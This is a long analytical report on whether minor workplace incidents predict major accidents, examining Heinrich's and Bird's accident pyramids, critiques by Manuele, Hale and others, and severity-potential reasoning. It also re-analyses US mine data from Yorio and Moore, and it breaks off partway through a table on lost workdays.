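# Do Minor Incidents Predict Major Accidents? The Accident Pyramid in Mining, Rail, Aviation, Nuclear Power, Healthcare, Manufacturing and AI

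## The accident pyramid and the four claims it makes

The accident pyramid depicts workplace accidents by severity, with one major accident at the top, a larger number of minor accidents below it, and a still larger number of events that hurt nobody at the base. Herbert William Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published the idea in 1931. It is also called Heinrich's triangle or, in a later version, Bird's triangle. Safety managers concluded from it that counting and reducing small events would make serious accidents rarer too, and companies have built safety programmes on that rule for decades. People now reason similarly about artificial intelligence when they take a growing number of incidents, or a single alarming one, as a sign of something worse to come.

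This report distinguishes two kinds of harmless event, near misses and precursors. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as a worker tripping over a cable and catching himself. The worst likely result of the trip was a broken bone. A precursor is an event that completes part of a known path to a specific major accident. A boiler relief valve failing to open during a test is a precursor because engineers can name the remaining steps to an explosion.

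### Heinrich's figures and where they came from

Heinrich was assistant superintendent of the engineering and inspection division at the Travelers Insurance Company in Hartford, Connecticut. His employer paid out when workers got hurt, so it had a financial interest in preventing injuries. In *Relation of Accident Statistics to Industrial Accident Prevention*, a 1929 paper for casualty actuaries, Heinrich complained that his industry's "cause-of-accident" codes did not record causes. For example, if a worker removed the guard from a lathe's gears, against instructions, and injured himself, insurers filed the case under metalworking machines, lathes and gears. That helped them set premiums but did little to help engineers prevent the next injury. Heinrich wanted to separate the cause (an unsafe practice) from the accident (a collision with some object) and the injury (a broken arm). The pyramid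 depends on this separation, because the same cause and the same kind of accident can result in a broken arm or no injury.

The ratio appeared in his book *Industrial Accident Prevention* two years later. Heinrich estimated that of every 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 1 causes a major injury. Many readers have misunderstood the word "major". The safety consultant Fred Manuele points out in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011) that Heinrich counted as major any case reported to an insurer or to the state compensation commissioner, and as minor a scratch, bruise or cut that needed only first aid. Most of his major injuries were not deaths, fractures or amputations. Manuele describes a safety director whose company had one death and 30 lost-time injuries in a year, and who took this as proof of the ratio, although all 31 cases were major by Heinrich's definitions.

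Later accounts often give 75,000 cases as the basis for the pyramid. *Examining the foundation*, a feature in the trade magazine Safety+Health, gives that number for the injury and illness cases Heinrich reviewed for his book, 12,000 from insurance records and 63,000 from plants. Manuele, however, connects these cases with a different result, Heinrich's statement that unsafe acts cause 88% of accidents, unsafe conditions cause 10%, and 2% are unpreventable. The first three editions of the book mention only an "interesting and absorbing study" as the basis for the ratio. The fourth edition, published in 1959, cites "over 5,000 cases" but doesn't explain why the figure took 28 years to appear.

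Heinrich also compared the causes of major, minor and no-injury accidents, using some 50,000 cases. Wright (2002) traces the history of the idea in a doctoral thesis, *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*, and notes that Heinrich allowed only one immediate cause per accident and seems to have assigned all the causes himself. Nobody can now check any of this work because the original files are lost. Dan Petersen, who prepared the fifth edition of Heinrich's book with Nestor Roos in 1980, told Manuele that they had only the earlier editions to work from.

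Frank Bird revised the pyramid from the 1960s onwards. At the Insurance Company of North America, he analysed 1,753,498 accident reports from 297 companies and arrived at four layers: 1 serious or disabling injury, 10 minor injuries, 30 accidents with property damage and 600 incidents with no visible damage. Bird drew the same lesson as Heinrich, and called it foolish to direct all effort at the few events at the top. A sample this large can estimate an average quite precisely, but that average may not hold in any one company or in the next year.

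### Four claims in one picture

Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, a study of American mines, reduce the theory to two tenets, one about the ratio and one about shared causes. Managers who use the pyramid rely on two further claims, so that there are four to test:

- The ratio claim: major, minor and harmless events occur in a stable proportion, such as 1 to 29 to 300.
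- The common cause claim: major accidents and minor events have the same pattern of causes.
- The predictive claim: a site, firm or period with more minor events will have more major accidents.
- The intervention claim: reducing minor events reduces major accidents.

Heinrich himself conflated several of these claims. In the 1931 passage that Wright reproduces, he makes a claim about prediction, that the frequency of major injuries "varies directly" with the frequency of no-injury accidents, and explains it with a claim about causes, that the predominant ones are "in average cases, identical". Neither claim follows from the ratio, as two invented workplaces illustrate.

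At a hypothetical roofing firm, crews often cut their hands on sheet metal and occasionally fall off roofs. Every year the firm records about 29 cuts for each serious fall. The ratio is stable because both kinds of accident increase in proportion to the hours worked, so the busiest crews have the most of both. Here the ratio claim and the predictive claim are true. The common cause claim is false because sharp edges cause the cuts and missing guard rails cause the falls. The intervention claim is also false, because giving the crews gloves nearly eliminates the cuts but leaves the number of falls unchanged.

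Now suppose two warehouses have leaking roofs, and wet floors cause every slip. In the first, the staff are young, and they slip 300 times a year and break one bone. In the second, the staff are older and walk more carefully, and they slip 100 times a year and break four bones. The common cause claim is true because wet floors cause both the slips and the fractures, and the intervention claim is true because mending the roofs would reduce both in each warehouse. The ratio claim is false because there are 300 slips per fracture in the first warehouse and 25 in the second. The predictive claim is also false because the warehouse with more slips has fewer fractures.

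Wright found the same confusion in the research literature. Researchers took counts that matched Heinrich's ratio as proof of common causes and counts that did not match as disproof, even though their data contained no information on causes.

### What the ratio studies measured

Several later studies are regularly cited as validation of the pyramid. *Pyramid Power* (Rebbitt, 2014), a review for safety practitioners, covers most of them, including Fletcher's 1972 study of a multinational company and Tye and Pearson's 1974–75 British study. National figures come from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the UK's workplace safety regulator, which published its second set in *The cost to Britain of workplace accidents and work-related ill health* (1999).

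| Study | Records | Layers, most severe first | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heinrich, 1931 | "over 5,000 cases" (stated in 1959) | major injury, minor injury, no injury | 1 : 29 : 300 |
| Bird, 1960s onwards | 1,753,498 reports from 297 companies | serious injury, minor injury, property damage, no visible damage | 1 : 10 : 30 : 600 |
| Fletcher, 1972 | 50 plants of one company in 12 countries | major injury, minor injury, damage or near miss | 1 : 19 : 175 |
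| Tye and Pearson, 1974–75 | 2,000 enterprises | fatal accident, minor injury, first aid, property damage, no injury | 1 : 3 : 50 : 80 : 400 |
| UK labour force survey, 1990 | national survey | death, major injury, absence of three days or more, minor injury | 1 : 280 : 1,320 : 1,975 |
| UK labour force survey, 1995–96 | national survey | as in 1990 | 1 : 207 : 1,402 : 2,754 |

Rebbitt's table lists the top event in the Tye and Pearson study as a death. One death for every three minor injuries is hard to believe, so the category probably included serious injuries too. In 1974 Swain reported the same ratio as Bird, and in 1985 Skiba estimated from West German accident records that there were 70,000 near accidents for every fatal one.

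All of these researchers counted events and sorted them by severity, so their work tests only the ratio claim. Swain's count agrees with Bird's, but it doesn't show whether the minor events shared causes with the serious ones, or whether reducing the minor events could have reduced the serious ones.

The studies mostly go against the ratio claim. Some of the disagreement in the table comes from different definitions, since a visit to the doctor could put a case in Heinrich's top layer, while the British surveys put deaths there. Comparing the two British surveys is fairer because they use the same categories. Between 1990 and 1995–96, the number of minor injuries per major injury rose from about 7 to about 13, while the number of major injuries per death fell by roughly a quarter. Rebbitt concludes that the ratios shift over time, but acknowledges that definitions of major and minor injury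 may have varied too.

The differences between industries are far larger. In British figures that Rebbitt reproduces, food manufacturing had 48 non-injury accidents for each injury that employers had to report to the authorities, hospitals had 195 and construction had 3,569. In a 1991 count for work in confined spaces such as tanks and sewers, there were only 1.2 minor injuries for each serious injury or death, because a person who enters a tank with too little oxygen is unlikely to suffer only a minor injury. At that ratio, a manager who waited for 29 minor injuries as a warning would see about 24 serious injuries or deaths in the meantime.

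*Is the Principle of a Stable Heinrich Ratio a Myth?* tests the ratio claim with British road accidents, emergency department visits and studies of medication errors. The proportions of minor, moderate and severe outcomes varied markedly in the medical data and changed systematically in the road data. Petersen and Roos had already conceded in 1980 that an office worker and a steel erector would not have the same ratio, and that 1 to 29 to 300 could at best be an average across such different jobs.

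One set of figures in Wright's review does bear on prediction. Groeneweg, a safety researcher, used statistics from international oil companies and found a correlation of 0.66 between the number of deaths and the number of lost-time injuries, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The correlation between deaths and milder injuries, which led only to a change of duties, was 0.47. Groeneweg warned that the companies applied different criteria and that some did not report the milder injuries at all. The figures also seem to be counts, not rates per hour worked. If so, a large company would have more deaths and more injuries, like the busy crews at the roofing firm, and part of the correlation would reflect only company size.

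### Manuele's critique and the reply

Manuele first criticizes Heinrich for changing how he described the accidents. In 1931, Heinrich included a chart stating that all 330 accidents "have the same cause", but he removed that statement from later editions. He described the accidents as "similar" and "of the same kind" in 1941, and as "of the same kind and involving the same person" in 1950. The numbers stayed the same, and Heinrich mentioned no new data. Manuele asks how the same records could support three different descriptions.

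Manuele also doubts that companies kept the records the ratio requires. If 5,000 cases were split 1 to 29 to 300, more than 4,500 of the files would have to describe accidents in which nobody was hurt, and companies in the 1920s rarely opened a file on such accidents. He also questions which accidents the ratio could fit. His example is a construction worker who steps backwards into an unguarded floor opening on the tenth storey. Under Heinrich's ratio, that worker would have a ten in eleven chance of escaping injury.

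Manuele's statistical evidence is weaker than his reading of the text. He cites American compensation claims from 1999 to 2003, when the drop in claims above $50,000 was about a fifth of the drop in claims below $2,000. This counts against the idea that serious injuries fall in the same proportion as minor ones, but since both kinds fell, it does not show that work on minor injuries had no effect. Figures in the 1980 edition have the same limitation. Over 40 years, the frequency of injuries in the United States fell by 80%, and the rate of deaths and permanent total disabilities fell by 67%. Petersen and Roos took the gap as evidence against Heinrich, while Wright thinks the figures look more like support because both rates fell. Neither reading is secure, because the figures do not separate the effect of preventing minor injuries from the effects of other changes in American workplaces over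 those decades.

The stronger evidence in the 1980 edition is that different kinds of accident tend to cause injuries of different severity. Electricity accounted for 13% of deaths and permanent total disabilities but a negligible share of temporary total disabilities. Handling materials accounted for 25% of temporary total disabilities but only 6% of the most severe cases. A company that addressed its most common injuries first would get to lifting early and electricity very late. Michael Taubitz, a former global safety director at General Motors, told Safety+Health that in the late 1980s he and his colleagues noticed that the exposures killing workers had nothing to do with the sprains and strains in the injury reports. He said senior managers believed in the triangle and were hard to persuade.

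Manuele concedes that frequent accidents may be a guide to severe ones where a high energy source is present, as with powered vehicles or electrical contact.

Heinrich's defenders answer that much of this criticism overlooks what he wrote. Carsten Busch, a safety manager who later published a book on Heinrich, went through the 1941 edition for *Discussing Heinrich, Part 1* (2011) and stressed the word "similar". He reads a pyramid as covering one kind of accident. On this reading, a manager can learn something from harmless slips on a staircase about the slip that breaks someone's neck, but has no reason to expect fewer slips to mean fewer refinery explosions. Busch adds that Heinrich does not seem to have regarded the ratio as a law. Heinrich wrote that the number of no-injury accidents would probably never be known exactly, and twenty pages later he printed a different ratio, 1 to 82 to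 2,553.

In *Discussing Heinrich, Part 3* (2011), a review of an earlier book by Manuele, Busch objected that Manuele focused too much on exact numbers and compared serious accidents in general with minor accidents in general, whereas Heinrich had compared accidents of the same kind. In *Heinrich's Local Rationality* (2019), Busch also criticizes a newer school of safety writers, arguing that they attribute claims to Heinrich that a proper study of his work does not support.

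Busch has a good case on the 1941 text but a weaker one on the 1931 text, where the main statement of the ratio did not yet include the word "similar". Manuele is right that the line about all 330 accidents having the same cause is not credible as a finding about thousands of unsorted accidents. If the line instead describes how Heinrich formed his groups, the common cause claim is true by definition and means only that one cause can have outcomes of different severity.

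Paul Difford replied to Manuele's article in 2012, arguing that no research had shown Heinrich to be wrong. But the files are gone, so research can't use them to show that he was right either. Rebbitt reports that Difford himself questions whether all accidents share common causes. He also disputes that fewer minor injuries bring a proportional fall in major ones, which is the part of the pyramid most safety programmes relied on.

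Restricting the pyramid to similar accidents also requires deciding which accidents are similar. The safety scientist Andrew Hale proposed in 2000 that each type of accident sequence should have its own pyramid but, as Wright notes, he did not say what makes two sequences similar. Wright gives a railway example of how difficult this can be to decide. A driver who passes a red signal may end up on a stretch of line where no other train can come or, after exactly the same lapse, in the path of another train. An investigator would group these two events together when sorting by cause, but not when sorting by what could have happened next.

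## What must be true for minor events to predict major ones

The two drivers in Wright's example make the same mistake, but only one of them can hit another train. Their mistakes differ in severity potential, the probability that an event of a given kind ends in a major accident. A plain count of events ignores this difference. To include it, one can take each kind of hazard at a site, multiply the number of events per year by their severity potential, and add up the results:

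expected major accidents per year = (frequency of A × severity potential of A) + (frequency of B × severity potential of B) + …

"Expected" means the long-run average, so a value of 0.2 corresponds to one major accident every five years. The formula simplifies a definition proposed in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), which describes risk as a "set of triplets", each made up of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences.

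Wright uses a railway crossing without barriers to explain why analysts should separate frequency from severity. The number of collisions there depends on how often road vehicles and trains reach the crossing at the same time, and on how often something then goes wrong, such as the warning lights failing or a driver trying to beat the train. The severity of a collision depends on other factors, such as the train's speed and weight and the number of passengers. Repairing the lights would therefore make collisions rarer, while slowing the trains would make each one less deadly.

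### A worked example

A hypothetical factory has two hazards. Workers cut or bruise themselves while handling boxes, and a crane sometimes drops part of its load, usually without hitting anyone.

| Hazard | Events per year | Severity potential | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: cuts and bruises | 980 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0098 |
| B: dropped loads | 20 | 1 in 100 | 0.2 |
| Both | 1,000 | about 1 in 4,800 on average | 0.2098 |

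A campaign that halves the cuts and bruises reduces the number of events by 49% and expected deaths by about 2%. Halving the dropped loads reduces expected deaths by about 48% but the number of events by only 1%, too small a change to notice in the annual figures. The number of events can also fall while expected deaths rise. If cuts and bruises drop to 700 a year and the crane drops twice as many loads, the factory has 26% fewer events and nearly twice the expected deaths.

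Real hazards differ about as much as these invented ones. In *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 2,983,110 nonfatal cases in private industry over 2023 and 2024 that led to days off, lighter duties or a transfer to another job. The Bureau published its figures on deaths for the same two years in *Fatal work injuries declined in 2024* (2026).

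| Type of event, 2023–24 | Nonfatal cases | Deaths | Nonfatal cases per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overexertion, repetitive motion, bodily conditions | 946,290 | at most 33 | at least 28,000 |
| Contact with objects and similar | 860,050 | 1,535 | 560 |
| Falls, slips and trips | 721,720 | 1,729 | 417 |
| Harmful substances and environments | 224,450 | 1,507 | 149 |
| Violent acts | 78,340 | 1,473 | 53 |
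| Transport | 121,330 | 3,879 | 31 |

The Bureau gives no separate figure for deaths from overexertion, but its listed categories cover all but 33 of the 10,353 deaths, so overexertion caused at most 33. The death figures also include government employees and the self-employed, whom the nonfatal figures leave out, so the actual numbers of cases per death are somewhat higher. This difference in coverage can't explain a 900-fold gap in cases per death between overexertion and transport. Halving overexertion cases would have reduced the nonfatal total by 16% and deaths by less than 0.2%, whereas halving transport accidents would have reduced the nonfatal total by 2% and deaths by 19%.

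Counting lost days would not help a manager find the dangerous work either. The median overexertion case led to 24 days of absence or restricted work and the median transport case to 21, so lifting looks slightly worse than driving.

The four claims behind the pyramid hold under different conditions. The ratio claim holds only if the average severity potential, 1 in 4,800 at the factory, is much the same everywhere. The predictive claim can hold despite some variation, provided that sites with many events don't tend to have milder ones. The intervention claim holds only if a safety programme reduces the hazards that contribute most to the formula's sum, which at the factory means the crane.

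The common cause claim matters because one underlying condition can raise the frequency of every hazard. Suppose the factory is short of staff, and tired workers have 50% more accidents of both kinds. Events rise from 1,000 to 1,500, and expected deaths also rise by 50%. A manager could then treat an increase in cut fingers as a warning about the crane, even though cut fingers never cause dropped loads. The remedy would still have to be more staff, because gloves would prevent the cuts, and so remove the warning, without making the crane operator any less tired.

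### Why almost any accident data form a pyramid

The factory's records would also form a pyramid. Over ten years they would contain about two deaths at the top and thousands of cuts, bruises and harmless drops at the bottom, even though the boxes have nothing to do with the crane. Records form a pyramid whenever severe outcomes are rarer than mild ones. This is true of most workplaces because most events release too little energy to kill anyone. Work in confined spaces is an exception, with only 1.2 minor injuries per serious one in the earlier count.

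*Serious work accidents and their causes* (2015) notes that most countries' accident statistics, including those of the European Union, form some kind of pyramid. This shape would appear whether or not minor and major accidents had common causes, so it isn't evidence that they do.

In *Some myths about industrial safety*, Hollnagel (2015) drew a pyramid of Danish animals, with one or two wolves at the top, then 5 bison, 100,000 horses and 28 million pigs. Nobody would try to control the wolves by reducing the number of pigs. Hollnagel also redrew Heinrich's 1, 29 and 300 as a pie chart, which shows the same numbers without making the major injury seem to depend on the minor ones.

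Definitions can differ even more widely than those that made the ratio studies hard to compare. One definition of a railway accident that Hollnagel collected requires a death, grievous harm to passengers or damage above 2.5 million rupees, and excludes people run over through their own carelessness. A Japanese definition includes any event that delays the first high-speed train of the day by more than ten minutes. Two railways with identical events would report very different ratios if each used a different one of these definitions.

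### Where causes overlap

In *Conditions of occurrence of major and minor accidents* (2002), Andrew Hale argues that each type of accident sequence should have its own pyramid. He says the general belief that major and minor accidents have similar causes rests on "careless reasoning" and can lead companies to put their safety effort in the wrong place. He does not reject the belief altogether, and in a 2000 seminar version of the paper he called it "only partly true".

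An object falling from a crane may kill the person below, graze him or miss. In this example of Hale's, which Lynn Dunlop retells in *Beyond the safety triangle* (2013), the same failure leads to all three outcomes and the difference is luck, so a company can learn how to prevent a death by investigating a miss. But Hale sees "only a very limited overlap" between the causes of major and minor injuries when he compares different hazards. For example, a large release of flammable chemicals kills more people on average than an object dropped from scaffolding.

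His main evidence comes from chemical plants. According to Wright, Hale found that almost all lost-time injuries at a Dutch plant happened away from the chemical process, for example when people walked around the site or used the stairs. Wright also describes a 1993 analysis in which Tinline and a co-author found little or no correlation between lost-time injuries and accidents in which chemicals escaped, either within companies or between them. Hale concludes that the industry will not prevent many disasters "by encouraging people to hold the handrail when walking down stairs".

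Wright objects that the ratio studies contain no data on causes. The 1993 analysis has none either, so it bears only on the claim that minor events predict major ones. The Dutch findings are more informative about causes, because a fall on the stairs and a leaking pipe clearly have different immediate causes. The two could still share an earlier cause, such as a management that neglects both stairs and pipes. If such shared causes were common, however, plants with more falls should also have more leaks, and the 1993 analysis found no such pattern.

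Hale's alternative is a deviation model, in which something departs from normal operation, people lose control, and damage follows unless a barrier or a quick recovery stops the sequence. For each small event, an analyst identifies the barriers that remain between it and a disaster. Severity potential is the probability that all of them fail, and it can change while the number of events stays constant. Suppose the factory's crane works above a fenced-off area. If someone removes the fence and a dropped load becomes ten times as likely to kill, the factory still has 1,000 events a year, but expected deaths rise from 0.2 to 2.

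The method depends on good estimates of severity potential, which are hard to obtain. Dunlop suggests starting with the amount of energy a process could release, but admits that this is little help at a site where many processes could release a great deal. Asking the people involved also has problems. In the confidential reporting system that Wright used for British railways, staff rated a third of the incidents they reported as potentially fatal. Wright suspects that some staff exaggerated so that managers would take them seriously, and that others imagined every possible failure happening together. The system's administrators tried a severity rating of their own, but it proved unreliable.

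Broad categories can hide differences in cause between minor and major events. In the American figures, harmful substances and environments caused 687 deaths in 2024, but 410 of these were drug and alcohol overdoses. Counting chemical burns would not help an employer predict most of the deaths in this category.

### Exposure, reporting and rarity

Even a count restricted to one hazard can mislead, because a site with ten times as many workers will have more cuts and more deaths whether or not the two are connected. Dividing by hours worked removes much of this effect, and anyone who tests the predictive claim on Yorio and Moore's data from more than 25,000 establishments has to make this adjustment first. But hours worked are a poor measure of exposure when only some of them involve the major hazard. If a chemical plant hires 200 office workers, its injury rate per hour will probably fall,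 while the chance of an explosion stays the same.

The reporting rate, the share of events that staff notice and record, causes a different error. Suppose one plant has 1,000 events a year and staff report 10% of them, while another has 500 and staff report 40%. The records will show 100 events at the more dangerous plant and 200 at the safer one. Hospitals face this problem constantly.

Reporting can change without anyone intending it. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), a reference work of the International Labour Organization, describes a study of accidents in metal cutting during which the recorded accident rate fell by nearly 40%. The rate fell because the researchers had added questions for each accident and many employees "could not be bothered" to report minor injuries any more, not because the work had become safer. It rose again in 1975, after the study.

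Reporting rates also distort ratios, because records include nearly every death but omit most harmless events. If a site has 300 harmless events for each major accident and staff report a tenth of them, its records show a ratio of 30 to 1. If a campaign then persuades staff to report half of them, the recorded ratio rises to 150 to 1 with no change in safety.

Counting major accidents directly would avoid some of these difficulties, but they are too rare. If sites in one group each average one major accident every 20 years, and sites in a safer group each average one every 40 years, a site in the more dangerous group has a 61% chance of going a decade without a major accident, and a site in the safer group has a 78% chance. Ten years without a major accident at a single site are therefore weak evidence that it belongs to the safer group.

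To distinguish the groups reliably, an analyst has to combine many sites and years. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of reporting one that does not exist, which correspond to the values 0.84 and 1.96 in the formula below. If accidents happen independently of one another, the number of site-years needed in each group is approximately:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 + 0.025) ÷ (0.05 − 0.025)² ≈ 940

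A company with 20 sites would need 47 years of records from before a new programme and another 47 from after it to tell whether the programme had halved its major accidents. By the same formula, it would need slightly less than one site-year of records from each period to detect a drop in minor events from 50 to 25 per site per year.

The pyramid appeals to managers largely because of this speed, since they want to know within months whether their work is having an effect. But the measurement is precise only for minor events. Whether major accidents have also become rarer depends on severity potential, which is hard to measure too because major accidents are rare. At the factory, cuts and bruises cause about one death per century, so the factory's own records could never confirm the figure of 1 in 100,000.

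### Warnings before disasters

Hale cites investigations of major accidents as evidence that warning signs always precede them. Even if he is right, this only tells us the probability of a warning given that a disaster happened. A manager who has just received a warning needs to know the probability of a disaster given that warning, which can be tiny even if every disaster was preceded by a warning.

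Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 chemical plants have an explosion in a given year, and that 9 of the 10 had a gas alarm in the months before. An inquiry would report that 90% of explosions followed an alarm. What the alarm is worth as a warning depends on the plants that did not explode:

| | Alarms are common | Alarms are uncommon |
|---|---|---|
| Plants with an alarm | 900 | 100 |
| Explosions among them | 9 (1%) | 9 (9%) |
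| Plants without an alarm | 100 | 900 |
| Explosions among them | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.1%) |

An alarm is useless as a predictor where alarms are common, because plants with one are no more likely to explode than the others. But where alarms are uncommon, a plant with an alarm is about 80 times as likely to explode as a plant without one. The alarm is then an excellent predictor, even though 91 of the 100 plants with one don't explode. A near miss can therefore deserve an urgent response even when an accident probably won't follow.

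Investigators seldom have the figures for such a comparison. After an explosion they read years of maintenance records, but nobody searches the records of undamaged plants as carefully. Hollnagel makes a related point about human error. Something goes wrong in perhaps 1 case in 10,000, and safety specialists often blame people for 80 to 90% of those cases. He asks whether people are also responsible for 80 to 90% of the 9,999 cases that go right.

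Critics of the pyramid can make the same mistake. According to Dunlop, Hale names the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, the explosion at Esso's Longford gas plant and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* as disasters at organisations with excellent safety records. These cases show that organisations with good records can have disasters, but to know whether safety records help predict disasters, we would also need to know how many organisations with good records had none and how often organisations with bad records had them. The 1993 analysis of chemical plants is better evidence for Hale's position because it compared the frequencies of both kinds of accident across companies.

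### When the count becomes a target

An accident count is most useful when nobody gains from changing it. If a company ties bonuses or contracts to a low count, people have a reason to lower it by whatever means are easiest. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, often stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

A manager at the factory who has to reduce recorded events by 20% can do so by preventing 200 cuts and bruises, which lowers expected deaths by about 1%. He can also hire a contractor to handle the boxes, so that the cuts go into another firm's records, or make reporting so unpleasant that workers don't report small injuries. Eliminating dropped loads from the crane would lower expected deaths by 95%, but it would reduce recorded events by only 2%.

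An employer may also be able to reclassify injuries. In Groeneweg's oil industry figures, an injury counted as a lost-time injury if the worker could not come in the next day, and as a restricted work case if the worker came in for lighter duties. An employer who finds an injured worker a desk job can therefore turn a lost-time injury into a restricted work case, which looks milder. Groeneweg remarked that restricted work cases were mainly the result of operational decisions. The correlation between the two categories was only 0.27, although they are neighbouring layers of the same pyramid.

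When a site has no target for minor incidents, a low count often reflects good management, and a well-managed site probably maintains its crane well too. Once there is a target, a low count may come from either good management or pressure on the people who report incidents, and an outsider can't tell which. In the metal-cutting study, a few extra questions eliminated a large share of the reports, and a bonus for meeting a target gives people a much stronger reason not to report.

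Requiring staff to report more does not solve the problem. Dunlop warns that people who have to report every small deviation, and see no benefit, will stop using the system or use it only when forced. If they do comply, the reports about the crane are mixed in with hundreds about boxes.

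## Mines in the United States: the strongest evidence for prediction

American mining has the records needed to test the predictive claim, covering many sites over many years and including the hours worked at each site. Morantz, Glickman and colleagues (2012) explain in *Designing a Pilot Program for Strategic Mine Safety and Health Improvements* that mine operators are the only private employers in the country legally required to report every injury, illness and death each quarter. The regulator, the Mine Safety and Health Administration, identifies each mine by a fixed number, so researchers can compare a mine's injuries in one year with its deaths the next.

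Yorio and Moore, who work at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency, made this comparison for 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012. Almost half were sand and gravel mines, about a quarter were stone quarries and a fifth were coal mines. In those years, 772 people died. A single disaster can kill many people, as the explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine killed 29 miners in 2010, so the researchers recorded only whether a mine had any deaths in a given year. They counted 668 fatal years, meaning years in which a particular mine had at least one death.

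In the year before a fatal year, mines averaged 5.48 injuries that led to lost or restricted workdays, compared with 0.53 in other years. Most of this tenfold gap comes from the size of the mines. Per 200,000 hours worked, the averages were 3.62 and 1.70, a twofold gap. But near misses were 15 times as frequent before a fatal year, and still nearly 7 times as frequent per hour worked.

### Adjusting for hours worked

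Yorio and Moore then fitted logistic models, which relate the odds of a fatal year to the number of lesser events in the year before:

log of the odds of a death this year = constant + B × (number of events last year)

The odds are the probability of a death divided by the probability of none. Raising e to the power B gives the odds ratio, the factor by which one additional event multiplies the odds. Deaths at any single mine are rare, so an odds ratio of 1.10 means a death is about 10% more likely. The table shows 95% confidence intervals in brackets, and a result is statistically significant if its interval excludes 1.

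| One more event of this kind last year | Events, 2000–2012 | Odds ratio, unadjusted | Odds ratio, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 1,613 | 6.63 (4.84–9.09) | 1.37 (1.05–1.82) |
| Lost-time injury (lost or restricted days) | 99,643 | 1.10 (1.07–1.14) | 1.01 (0.99–1.02) |
| Reportable injury (treatment beyond first aid, no lost days) | 47,643 | 1.19 (1.12–1.26) | 1.01 (0.98–1.04) |
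| Near miss | 22,140 | 1.08 (1.04–1.12) | 1.02 (1.01–1.03) |

Without adjustment for hours worked, all four kinds of event predict a death. After adjustment, only disabling injuries and near misses remain significant. Lost-time and reportable injuries, which make up 86% of the events and are the ones most safety programmes try to reduce, then have almost no predictive value. Hours worked are a strong predictor by themselves, and doubling them multiplies the odds of a death by about 1.7.

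*Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020), a version of the study for the mining industry, treats the two columns as upper and lower bounds. Leaving hours out of the model mixes the effect of mine size with the effect of injuries, so the odds ratios are too high. But the researchers worry that including hours may hide part of the injuries' real effect. They conclude that one more lost-time or reportable injury raises the likelihood of a death by as little as zero or as much as 10 to 19%.

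The upper bound is useful to an inspector who knows only the injury counts and wants to guess where the next miner will die, but it is a poor guide to whether a mine is dangerous for its size. The lower bound may understate a real effect, because the adjusted model controls for the other three kinds of event as well as hours. If bad management causes all four kinds, controlling for three of them removes most of the information the fourth could provide.

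An error in the other direction is also possible, because the adjusted model does not account for the type of mine. In a separate study of American coal mines, *Enhancing severe injury surveillance*, Poplin, Miller and colleagues (2013) found that the odds of a death were 3.1 times as high underground as at surface mines with the same number of employees. Some of the lesser events in Yorio and Moore's data may predict deaths mainly because they are more common in underground mines.

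### What counted as a near miss

This is a particular concern with near misses. Regulators don't require mines to report every minor event. Reportable events without injury include unplanned roof falls, explosions of dust or gas, floods, failures of hoisting equipment, fires that burn for more than 30 minutes and incidents that trap a worker for at least 30 minutes. Many of these are precursors. A roof fall, for example, could have been a fatal accident if a miner had been underneath.

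Moore and colleagues list the ten most common causes for each level of severity. Five of them appear below. "Powered haulage" covers trucks, conveyors and similar transport.

| Cause | Deaths | Disabling injuries | Lost-time injuries | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered haulage | 28.9% | 14.9% | 10.0% | 0.4% |
| Machinery | 18.8% | 23.9% | 11.3% | under 0.3% |
| Slip or fall | 9.8% | 3.0% | 24.7% | under 0.3% |
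| Roof fall | 8.8% | 2.5% | 3.4% | 73.2% |
| Handling material | at most 1.3% | 46.3% | 33.7% | under 0.3% |

The common cause claim fits these data poorly, at least for immediate causes. Roof falls make up nearly three quarters of the near misses but fewer than a tenth of the deaths, while haulage, the leading cause of death, hardly appears among the near misses. A third of lost-time injuries come from handling material, which kills very few miners. As a rough measure of severity potential, combining these percentages with the totals gives about 200 nonfatal reports for each death from a falling roof or a collapsing rock face, and at least 5,000 for each death from handling material.

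So the significant result for near misses is good evidence that mines with many serious failures have more deaths. It doesn't cover events like a worker tripping over a cable and catching himself, because the data didn't include them.

Both papers also say that it would take about 83 near misses to match the effect of one disabling injury. That number seems to come from dividing 6.63 by 0.08, which would be correct if the effects added up. In a logistic model they multiply, so *n* near misses raise the odds by a factor of 1.08 to the power *n*. The correct number is:

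ln 6.63 ÷ ln 1.08 ≈ 25

Eighty-three near misses would multiply the odds by almost 600. The figure of 25 is also imprecise, since the confidence interval for near misses alone gives a range of 17 to 48, and the adjusted odds ratios give about 16. A manager who accepted the published figure would underrate a roof fall by a factor of three or more.

### Lost days and the search for a triangle

Yorio and Moore report that a safety triangle exists in mining under some definitions of severity. They looked for odds ratios that shrink as events become milder, whereas Heinrich's triangle compares the number of events at each level of severity. The counts in their data do not form a pyramid. The mines reported more than four times as many lost-time injuries as near misses, because the reporting rules leave out most harmless events. The study therefore can't test Heinrich's original ratio claim.

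With the regulator's own categories, the odds ratios do not rise steadily with severity either. Without adjustment, a reportable injury predicts a death better than a lost-time injury, which is more severe. The researchers therefore tried measuring severity by lost and restricted workdays, comparing mines that had such days with mines that had none.

| Lost and restricted days at the mine last year | Odds ratio, unadjusted | Odds ratio, adjusted for hours |
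|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 2.55 | 0.95 (not significant) |
| 17–100 | 6.30 | 1.75 |
| More than 100 | 17.34 | 2.69 |

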